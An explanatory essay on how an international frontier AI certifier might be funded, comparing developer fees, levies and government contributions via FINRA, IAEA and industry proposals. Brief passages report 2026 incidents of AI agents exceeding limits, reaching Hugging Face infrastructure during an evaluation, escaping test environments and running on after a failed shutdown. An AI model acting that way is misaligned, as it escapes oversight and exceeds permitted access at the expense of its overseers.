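# Could developer fees pay for an international frontier AI certifier?

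## What an AI certifier would do and who could pay for it

Certification is a formal decision that a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard. Forestry, shipping and aviation all rely on some form of it, and since 2023 researchers have proposed extending it to the most capable AI systems. An AI certifier would decide whether a developer, a model or a training run (the long computation that produces a model) meets a safety standard. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

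The argument for certifying AI internationally is that people can use a model, or suffer from its misuse, far from the country that regulates its developer. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made this point in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. They also listed jobs that an international body might take on, including monitoring compliance by running audits and evaluations and issuing certificates or licences. At the time, they found early work on standards and very little certification.

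An AI certifier would need specialist staff, secure facilities and close access to unreleased models year after year, and the companies best able to pay for this are the ones it would examine. This raises the risk of capture, where a regulator serves the firms it regulates rather than the public. A certifier funded by developers may be more exposed to capture than one funded by taxes, but it may also be the only kind with enough money to do the work properly.

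### Four things to certify

Who pays for certification depends largely on what is certified. A certifier could assess a country's regulation, a developer, a training run, or a finished model before release.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed proposal for an International AI Organization that would certify states, and deliberately not firms or AI projects. States would first agree on minimum standards, and each would then write them into its own law. The paper sketches three kinds of licence that these laws could use: one for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of computing effort), one for firms that train large models, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The organisation would examine both the law and the state's capacity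 to enforce it, then certify the state or refuse.

The pressure to comply would come from trade. Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also withhold advanced chips from those countries. In a stricter variant, a state must write these restrictions into its own law before it can obtain a certificate, so that they apply by default, without a new political decision. Aviation already has a similar system. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its aviation industry and publishes the result, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar airlines from a country whose oversight falls short.

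Under this scheme the certifier's clients are states, so states are also the obvious payers. Developers would deal with their own national regulator, which could choose whether to charge them for a licence. Trager and colleagues favoured this arrangement for reasons of secrecy rather than funding, because international inspectors inside the leading firms would learn how those firms build their systems, and that knowledge could spread. They did leave room for some firm-level work. A state without the capacity to monitor its own developers could ask the organisation to do it as a service, which would save the state the cost of building an agency. A fee would suit that service well, but the bill would go to the state, which might pass it on to developers.

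Certifying a developer means judging how well the company protects its models from theft, how it manages risk, and whether it followed the rules last time. The certification covers a period of time, so a yearly fee paid by the company suits it.

Before a training run, the developer files a plan that describes the data, the training procedure and the hardware, and the certifier decides whether the run may start. The developer therefore pays before it has earned anything from the model. How many companies would have to file depends on the compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals, whose suggested thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. A high threshold would leave only a handful of very large payers, and lowering it would add many small ones and a lot of paperwork. Some of these proposals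 would allow the largest runs only in a joint international laboratory, which would leave no private developer to charge for them.

Before issuing a release certificate, the certifier, or a laboratory working for it, tests the finished model for dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. The developer, which has already paid for training, waits for the result. The tests may not be good enough to support a certificate. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, that evaluations could not yet show with confidence that a system is safe. If that is still true, a certificate would rest partly on judgement, where a payer's influence is hardest to detect.

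A check at release may also come too late. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents went beyond their intended limits. In one, during an OpenAI evaluation in July, agents reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. All of the incidents happened during testing, before any customer had the system, so a certifier that checked only releases would not yet have reviewed the systems involved.

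A certifier could assess more than one of these objects. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that requires audits of models, information security and governance practices, under an international network of AI safety institutes with the power to pause development. Forestry adds another layer of oversight. More than forty certification bodies inspect firms against the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council, and a single accreditation body inspects those certification bodies. An international AI body could play the same role as the accreditation body, inspecting assessment companies or national agencies. Its fees would then probably come from them rather than from developers.

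### Where the money could come from

An international body can draw on five main kinds of income.

| Income | How it works | What makes it fall |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Each member state owes the organisation a compulsory payment, on a scale that the members have agreed. | A large member pays late, refuses or leaves. |
| Voluntary contributions | Governments, foundations or companies give what they choose, often for a named purpose. | A donor changes its priorities. |
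| Fees for service | Whoever asks for a review, a licence or technical help pays for it. | Fewer applications arrive. |
| Levies | Every firm above a threshold pays a compulsory periodic charge, whether or not it has anything under review. | Firms merge, shrink or move out of reach. |
| Endowment | Donors supply a large sum at the start, and the investment returns pay the running costs. | Returns disappoint, or costs outgrow them. |

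The certifier's legal form limits how it can be funded. Trager and colleagues considered a UN agency, an independent non-profit and a public-private partnership, and noted that private bodies tend to act faster while intergovernmental ones have more legitimacy. A body without member states cannot collect contributions from them, and a levy needs governments willing to make the firms in their territory pay. Fees and gifts require neither member states nor government compulsion, so a private certifier could start on them fairly quickly.

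A tax-funded government programme can also accept non-cash gifts from developers. According to *Budget Bytes*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK, the UK government's autumn 2026 budget included another £120 million for the AI Security Institute. It also set up a separate biosecurity initiative, to which OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in model credits and access.

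Different types of developer fee create different incentives. A developer pays a submission fee when it submits a run or a model for review, whatever the verdict. It pays an approval-contingent fee only if the certifier approves, which gives the certifier a direct financial reason to say yes. A levy does not depend on any single review. Each of these needs a fee base, meaning the set of firms that pay and the quantity (revenue, spending, number of submissions) on which the certifier calculates the charge. Charging by revenue puts most of the cost on companies with large sales, while charging by submission puts it on those that train or release most often and might encourage developers to submit less.

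Certifiers can also separate payment from certification decisions, for example with a pooled fund or a firewall. All firms pay into a pooled fund, which pays the assessors, so that no firm pays its own assessor. A firewall is a set of rules that keeps the staff who decide on certification out of fee setting, fee collection and relations with payers. Both public agencies and private bodies can use these arrangements, including self-regulatory organisations, which are private bodies that an industry funds to write and enforce its rules, usually under a government regulator. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that the three companies modelled their planned authority on FINRA.

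### Why frontier AI is a hard case

Forest owners have a commercial reason to pay for inspection because certified timber can sell for a higher price to buyers who trust the label. There are many owners, so an inspector need not depend much on any one of them. Frontier AI, by contrast, has only a handful of leading companies. If five of them shared a certifier's costs equally, each would know that its departure would cut the budget by a fifth.

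Those companies are also based mainly in the United States and China. Trager and colleagues observed that atomic power and aviation were easier to govern because the great powers had broadly shared interests in them. They noted that AI lacks this advantage, since a government might use an international monitor to learn what a rival's firms can do. Funding adds to the difficulty, because other governments will suspect the country whose firms pay the most of buying influence, and the body can run short of money if a country's firms refuse to pay.

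Chesterman and Hall (2026), who were both involved in the work of the UN's advisory body on AI, argue in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that the rivalry between the United States and China is secondary. They see the main problem as one between public authority and private companies, since every state faces a technology in private hands with little public oversight. They would let a coalition of willing states begin without waiting for the two countries. That seems workable for shared standards and research, but much less so for a certifier funded by developers' fees, because most of the fees would come from those two countries.

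A certifier's decision could also cost a developer revenue. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. No certifier was involved, but a refused or late certificate could have much the same effect. If a model earned $20 billion a year (a round figure for illustration), 18 days offline would cost its developer about $1 billion. Such a developer could easily pay a review fee of a few million dollars. The problem is that a certifier short of money would face payers for whom a faster or more favorable answer is worth far more than the fee.

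### Where things stand in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no international body certifies frontier AI. There are proposals, pledges, and a mix of government rules, which Biometric Update describes as ranging from a voluntary federal process in the United States to binding duties in California and the European Union.

In July 2026, Chesterman and Hall proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would keep a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments build up their own regulators. It would not license every model. They want companies to take part in the discussion without controlling it. The design largely prevents companies from gaining control through funding, since an agency that issues few or no licences has little to charge developers for.

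Governments have taken some steps towards common evaluation. Stan reports that 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies that committed on 9 November to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The declaration calls for independent third-party evaluation overseen by national authorities, but it does not create an international body to issue certificates or specify who would pay for the evaluations. The developers make a weaker commitment, to support outside evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk.

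OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed the agreement. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not, and that nobody had yet explained how the commitments would be enforced. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacks teeth. A fee that relied on these signatures would miss several of the largest potential payers and lack the backing of the US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most.

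On 4 December LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies behind the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British-American conference charity. The principles are pledges about conduct and don't set up a certifier. The UN General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December to prepare for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. It is still undecided who would enforce any common rules.

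Nobody has built an international frontier AI certifier, and people give three answers to who should pay for one. Some say developers should pay for the certification of their own work. Others say governments should pay, as they do for other public functions. A third group would collect a compulsory levy from developers and put it into a pooled fund. These groups disagree on five questions: whether an assessor goes easy on the firm that pays it, what happens if the certifier's income depends on approving runs and releases, whether a few firms can fund it without controlling it, which fee rules would separate its income from its verdicts, and whether American and Chinese developers would pay the same body at all.

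## The case for charging the developers

The simplest argument for charging developers is that they create the need for certification. A few companies build the frontier models that must be tested for whether they can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and those companies keep the income from the models. Environmental policy has long applied the same reasoning to polluters. The argument is especially persuasive for an international body, because most of the world's taxpayers live in countries with no frontier developer and would otherwise pay to review products made elsewhere.

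Developers can also afford to pay. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That is several hundred times the £120 million that the latest UK budget added for the AI Security Institute. The US government's testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders worry CAISI lacks the money and expertise to examine increasingly complex models. Insiders have an obvious interest in an industry-run alternative. Still, CAISI has not looked stable. Its director resigned in July after about three months in the job, according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026).

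Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, added a practical reason in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay he published on 14 July 2026. In its only sentence on funding, he wrote that the money "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because a testing body has to attract the best technical staff and buy enough computing power to test at scale. Someone who can find a hidden dangerous ability in an unreleased model can usually get a job at the company that built it, on pay that a government agency would struggle to match. The computing is expensive because testers may have to run a model many times, on long tasks, before it does anything alarming.

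All of this shows that the certifier needs a wealthy source of funds, but a government could provide the money by taxing the developers and passing it on. The best argument for charging developers directly is political. Kahn pointed out that the Trump administration had repeatedly rejected a licensing regime for AI, and that a body funded by the labs rather than the taxpayer would probably appeal more to the White House.

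### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis wants the United States to set up a Frontier AI Standards Body, either as a public-private partnership under federal oversight or as a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. The body would choose benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) and set thresholds on them. Any model above the thresholds would count as frontier-class, whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer released it openly. Models from start-ups and universities that fell below the thresholds would be exempt, and their makers would presumably owe no fees.

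A frontier developer would give the body its model up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help where national security was at stake. Developers would advise on the tests at first, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter to begin with.

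Most of these costs are fixed. Specialist staff, secure computers and a new set of secret tests cost about the same whether developers submit three or ten models in a quarter, so charging per submission would give the body an uneven income. Hassabis does not say how he would divide the bill among developers.

Under his proposal, submission would be voluntary until the tests had proved "effective and robust", after which a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the US market. During the voluntary stage, a developer that disliked its treatment could withhold its next model and perhaps its next payment, while the body was still writing its tests and deciding how strict to be. Once a pass became compulsory, a developer could avoid the tests only by giving up American customers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the research organisation LawZero,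 accepted the pragmatic case for starting with volunteers. But in comments that Kahn quotes, he said the plan needs a clear and precise route to compulsion, and he asked for independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described a governing board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, alongside members from industry, government and the open-source community. He hoped it would be running before the end of the year. He also expected companies to want the "frontier" label, which he called "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". The label would give developers something in return for their money, as a timber label does for forest owners. But a developer would earn it by building a powerful model and would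 keep it even if the model proved unsafe, so the label offers little reason to fund strict testing.

Some safety researchers thought the plan was much too weak. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, thezvi quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was disappointed that it included no plan for what happens once the body finds a model dangerous. This is a little harsh, because Hassabis would eventually bar failing models from the US market and let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Soares's criticism is stronger for the voluntary stage, when a bad result would have no set consequence. A slowdown would also put pressure on the funding, since the body would be asking the companies that pay for it to delay their own income.

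### What Google and ControlAI would charge for

A month before Hassabis's essay, Google, his company's parent, published a similar plan in more detail. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), funded by industry and overseen by a federal agency with a final veto. Google cites precedents including FINRA, the New York Stock Exchange, state bar associations and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets rules for the power grid. It argues that a FARO could pay market-rate salaries and employ people with security clearances. The board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, but Google does not say which group would have the majority.

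A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Google would accept a temporary threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, a hundred times the lowest model-licence threshold in Trager and colleagues' proposal. A capability test would later replace the compute threshold.

Each developer could also pay an outside auditor to check once a year whether it had followed its own published safety rules. The developer could respond to the findings and propose fixes before the auditor finished the report, which would go confidentially to the FARO. Auditors would judge the models themselves only after the FARO had settled on technical standards. Google's plan therefore puts a well-funded body at the top but leaves much of the checking to firms that depend on the developer for repeat business. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*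 raises the related worry that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem as well as recommending rules for it.

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the US to prohibit AI that surpasses humans at general tasks, which is close to what Hassabis has spent his career trying to build. Yet its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* also suggests that fees from regulated companies could pay for oversight, "to align incentives and to ensure prompt regulatory action". The paper calls on Congress to turn the US AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator, led by commissioners whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. It cites the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which charges drug companies for reviewing their products. The fees allow the agency to hire more reviewers, so applicants wait less.

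ControlAI's regulator would issue licences for training runs above 10²⁵ operations, for data centres and cloud providers above 10¹⁷ operations per second, and for applications that use a licensed model. If every licence carried a fee, cloud companies and software firms would share the cost with the developers. This fee base would be far broader than the one Hassabis or Google has in mind, and would make the regulator less dependent on any one laboratory. It would also include many firms whose products pose no catastrophic risk, and it would be harder to justify charging those firms on the ground that they create the danger.

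All three plans are for American bodies. Hassabis calls his a strong starting point for shared international standards, and Google suggests how a US body might lead to them. Foreign governments would sign reciprocity agreements with Washington and automatically accept any model that the FARO had verified. Kahn compares this to medicines, where many national regulators rely heavily on FDA decisions. Other governments could use the certificates without paying for the tests, but they would have no obvious say over the tests or the fees, and a French or Canadian developer would be paying an organisation that answers to Washington. Kahn adds that control over access to the US market gives no leverage over a model that a government builds for its own military. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* identifies China as the clearest gap, since Hassabis does not explain how a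 US body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

### How FINRA raises its money

FINRA is a common example, and its finances are a good reason to use it. Its members' fees pay for it to write rules for brokers, license securities professionals and watch the markets for manipulation, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, oversees FINRA.

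The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 obliges nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA. FINRA charges its members recurring fees that rise with their revenue, their number of registered staff and their trading, and it charges separately for particular jobs, such as registering a new broker. To change a fee, FINRA files the change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The new fee can take effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend it and can then approve or reject it. The Act requires FINRA's fees to be reasonable and fairly allocated among those who pay.

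A brokerage that resents an investigation cannot stop paying FINRA without leaving the business. FINRA also has thousands of members, so losing an ordinary firm would have little effect on its budget. The SEC could step in if FINRA tried to overcharge its members or set fees that favored the largest ones.

Frontier AI, by contrast, has only a handful of possible payers, no law that makes them join an industry body, and no established regulator to check the fees. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. Google's example of the power grid, where a different federal agency supervises the industry body, suggests that this is too strong. Google names the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments as possible supervisors for a FARO, but Congress would probably have to give any of them new powers before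 it could enforce the FARO's rules and fees. An international certifier would be in a worse position because there is no international equivalent of the SEC. Governments would have to create one by treaty or share the job among their national regulators.

Kahn collects several complaints that FINRA is too lenient even with these protections. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of serving the brokerages that fund it ahead of investors. Brad Bennett, who once ran its enforcement department, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, while SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG isn't neutral, because it advises firms that bring or defend securities lawsuits. The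 missing labels are evidence of leniency, but they don't show that the fees caused it, since a government agency might have been just as slow to use a new power.

### From a federal plan to a private one

For a few weeks it looked as though Washington might create the missing regulator. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The SEC would have overseen the new body. Kahn reported that the heads of Microsoft, Block and Box had endorsed Hassabis's idea, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, who usually opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government control.

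The plan then stalled. Stan reports that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. Public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia caused the delay, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that relays reporting by The Information, a US technology publication. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

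Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were soon working on a shared standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dated their talks to before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. The name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and a target date of late 2026 or early 2027 followed nine days later. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a body that the companies would create on their own, without government oversight.

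According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out what the developers' existing voluntary promises require, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted to add to the tests that CAISI already runs, but nobody had settled how to split the work. The people under discussion for the leadership included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and two former White House technology officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 says only that the companies had not yet contacted some of the people on the list.

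None of these reports gives a funding rule. They do not say whether the three founders would split the costs equally, whether later members would pay to join, or who would approve the budget. The listed duties leave several possibilities open. If SAFA certified auditors but did no testing itself, it could be fairly small and charge the auditors. If it tested models, it would need the talent and computing power that Hassabis described, and the founders would almost certainly have to pay for most of it.

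The same companies have pooled money before, on a much smaller scale. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and contributed to its AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* puts the fund at a little over $10 million, some of it from charitable foundations. The fund gives grants to researchers and has no power over any developer's releases, so it is weak evidence of what the companies would pay a body that could block them.

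On 3 December, US officials returned to the subject in a looser form when they met six companies that had signed the administration's AI accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January. Each company will presumably pay the auditor it hires. If SAFA keeps to its timetable, it may open after its founders have chosen the kind of auditors it is supposed to certify.

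Amodei, one of the founders, seems unconvinced that a private body is enough. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described him in July as wanting something like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. On 30 November he repeated the call for legislation. UA.News reports that government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban a release. This is compatible with developer fees if someone other than the developers grants the licences, because licensed testers could still charge developers for their work.

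### Objections from Cohere, Meta and Nvidia

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells AI to businesses, objects to its larger rivals writing the rules. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told an investment summit in Toronto that a small group of Silicon Valley companies should not be in charge of making AI safe. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he accepted that the risks are real but wanted the public and governments to decide on the solutions after consulting industry. He was especially wary of Amodei's request for an exemption from US antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that the labs could work together on safety. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, had a similar reaction. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that he is "deeply suspicious" of companies that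 seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warns that this could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

Hassabis's original design partly answers this objection. It exempts models below the frontier, gives independent members a majority on the board and includes federal oversight, so rivals would not have the last word on standards or fees. SAFA has dropped the government oversight and has yet to settle its membership. 李 reports that some people in the industry already fear it will shut open-source developers out of standard-setting. Cohere's objection is therefore much stronger against SAFA than against the July proposal. Three companies with large revenues could agree on a fee that they would hardly notice but a smaller developer could not afford, without needing approval from any outside authority.

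Gomez did not object to outside testing itself. BetaKit reported that Cohere signed the Paris declaration in November, and that the companies signing it agreed to allow some independent testing of their models.

Meta's objection goes further, because it would leave a joint certifier with nothing to do. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat. His reason, Fladgate reports, is that labs already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. The argument has some merit, since an AI agent that breaks into a customer's systems is bad for business, and a company knows its own models better than an outside inspector does. But in September, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all confirmed that models had escaped from test environments, according to Fladgate, and in one case an automatic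 shutdown failed and a model kept running for more than two hours. Incentives did not prevent these incidents, though a certifier might not have either, since a review 30 days before release might have come too late.

Meta's position has shifted slightly since then. It is among the companies that have agreed to hire an outside auditor, and in November Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, called for urgent progress on safety and control, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*. He did not offer to help pay for a shared body. 李 reports that SAFA's first round of assessments would probably leave Meta out, so one of the richest developers would contribute nothing while its competitors bore the cost and the delay.

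According to 李, Huang objects because he has general doubts about adding new AI regulation. Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, so it would lose sales if a certifier delayed large training runs, and ControlAI's data-centre licences would apply directly to many of its customers. Supporters of the FINRA model can reply that their plans cover only the few most capable models, but that argument did not stop the federal version from stalling. In the FINRA model, which the industry says it is copying, a government supervisor reviews the fees. By helping to stall the federal version, Huang and Zuckerberg also helped to remove that supervisor.

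## The case for governments paying

Protection from a dangerous AI model is what economists call a public good, a benefit that reaches people whether or not they have paid for it. If a certifier stops the release of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, people in Nairobi and Lima gain as much as the developer's customers. The developer keeps only a small part of that benefit, so it will tend to buy less testing than the world needs. Governments usually use taxes to pay for public goods such as defence and epidemic monitoring.

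This shows that somebody has to make payment compulsory, but a government could compel developers as easily as taxpayers. The better argument against industry money is that it can shape the certifier's agenda. Before judging any model, the certifier's staff have to decide which harms count, how to measure them and how much risk is acceptable. A payer can influence those choices without asking for a lenient verdict, and nobody would find the influence by checking the verdicts afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, expect the public to distrust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

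They also expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry as a judge of international standards. Countries with no frontier developer have even less reason to accept one, because none of their companies pay the fees and their regulators don't oversee the companies that do. Their acceptance matters because a certificate has little value if the countries that import the model ignore it. If governments paid, each of these countries would contribute and could expect a vote in return.

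### The limits of self-regulation

In September 2026 two writers at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive US think tank, argued against leaving AI safety to the industry. Wilkins (2026) observed in *Fear Itself* that AI companies were warning about their own technology while asking for more room to regulate themselves. She wants public power and democratic oversight instead, with workers and civil society taking part.

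Nine days later her colleague Graham Steele drew on the history of financial crises in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), which allows self-regulatory organisations a narrow role. He worries that policymakers rushing to respond to frightening incidents will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) quotes his conclusion that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but cannot substitute for one.

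The history of US securities regulation supports him. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually sceptical of regulators, describes how experience showed that FINRA's predecessor and the stock exchanges were not doing everything the markets needed. In 1975 Congress responded by giving the SEC more power to change the private bodies' rules, write its own and enforce the law directly. The private bodies survived, but under much closer public control. An international AI certifier that began with industry money would have no public authority above it to tighten control in this way.

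Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create that authority at home. On 2 December they called for a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They think laws aimed at a few frontier companies may be necessary now but will miss many of the harms, because AI depends on cloud computing, search engines and app stores that Congress never properly regulated. An agency this broad would be hard to fund from model-review fees, since much of its work would concern companies that never submit a model.

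### Three jobs and who would pay for them

Nguyen and colleagues make a more practical argument. Two of them held senior AI posts in the US government, Vinh Nguyen at the National Security Agency and Elham Tabassi at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They think a body inspired by FINRA could be reasonable, but they do not trust its board to offset the influence of industry money. FINRA's board has more public members than industry representatives, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from public priorities. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for credit ratings before the 2008 crisis.

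Their answer is to split the work into three jobs, with separate organisations and separate money.

The first job is writing the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only neutral money from outside the industry should fund this work. According to the article, "no dollar generated by an AI company" should influence the process. Taken literally, that would rule out even a special tax on developers for standards work. Governments are the obvious source of neutral money, though foundations could also provide it.

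Industry money would pay for the second job, building and maintaining shared testing tools. Developers could contribute through an engineering body such as MLCommons, a consortium that runs common benchmarks for AI systems. Every evaluator would then use similar tools, so results from London and Washington could be compared.

Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would do the third job, the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing the RAND Corporation, which can handle classified research, with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Together they could coordinate the evaluators who already work in governments, universities and non-profits.

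The split protects the standards better than a single budget would, but industry money could still affect the results through the tools. If the shared software cannot run an AI agent for more than a day, no evaluator will learn what the agent does on the third day. Nguyen and colleagues also leave open who would pay the evaluators, which is a serious gap because skilled staff and long test runs would probably cost far more than writing specifications. They say industry can fund and staff most of what is missing, which suggests they would accept some industry money to pay evaluators too.

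They would tie that money to access. Developers now decide for each release whether to let outsiders examine the model under a non-disclosure agreement. Under their plan, developers would promise several years of both funding and access in the same agreement, including access to models they use only internally. A developer could not then quietly withdraw either one. This would help most in the middle of an agreement, when a bad result might tempt a developer to cut off the testers, and much less at renewal, when an unhappy developer could refuse both at once.

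Their advice on what to certify is also a reason for steady funding. They would certify a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring, because models change too fast for a single test to mean much. Yearly payments suit this work better than a charge for each model.

Finally, the article proposes reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protecting money for assessing effects on privacy and other rights. Allied governments might still resent paying for findings they cannot read. The plan has three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. Washington would presumably control the classified details.

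### How the nuclear agency pays for inspections

Governments already fund international inspections through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safeguards inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. About 800 inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field checks each year, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, an Asia-Pacific Leadership Network article by John Carlson and former IAEA chief of staff John Tilemann. Member states pay for these inspections through assessed contributions, and a country's bill does not depend on how many inspections it receives or what the inspectors find.

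The IAEA starts with the scale that the UN General Assembly uses to divide the UN's regular budget, which reflects each country's capacity to pay. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) gives the United States, the largest payer, a base rate of 25%, compared with the 22% it owes at the UN. The 21 countries at the bottom owe 0.001% each. The agency multiplies every other country's UN percentage by about 0.962 so that the rates add up to 100%.

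The agency then divides its bill in two. The draft scale for 2026 put €172.4 million into safeguards and €266.6 million into everything else, a total of €439.0 million. Members pay for everything else at their base rates. For safeguards, a long-standing arrangement shields many members from part of the cost, although the agency has been phasing it out since 2006. One group of countries still pays only 88% of its base rate. A group of 32 unshielded members covers the remaining safeguards cost.

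Under a scale like this, taxpayers in countries without a frontier developer would pay very little, which weakens the argument that developers should pay in order to spare them. A country at the bottom of the IAEA's scale owes about €4,400 a year, while the United States and China together cover 45% of the agency's budget, according to APLN.

An AI certifier could shift even more of the cost onto the countries with developers. In *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (2024), the legal scholar Justin Curl points out that the International Maritime Organization bases its dues on the size of each member's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization on each member's share of trade. He wants an AI body to likewise use a measure that suits its work. A certifier might choose the computing power that each country's developers use for training, but the United States and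 China would then pay almost the whole bill.

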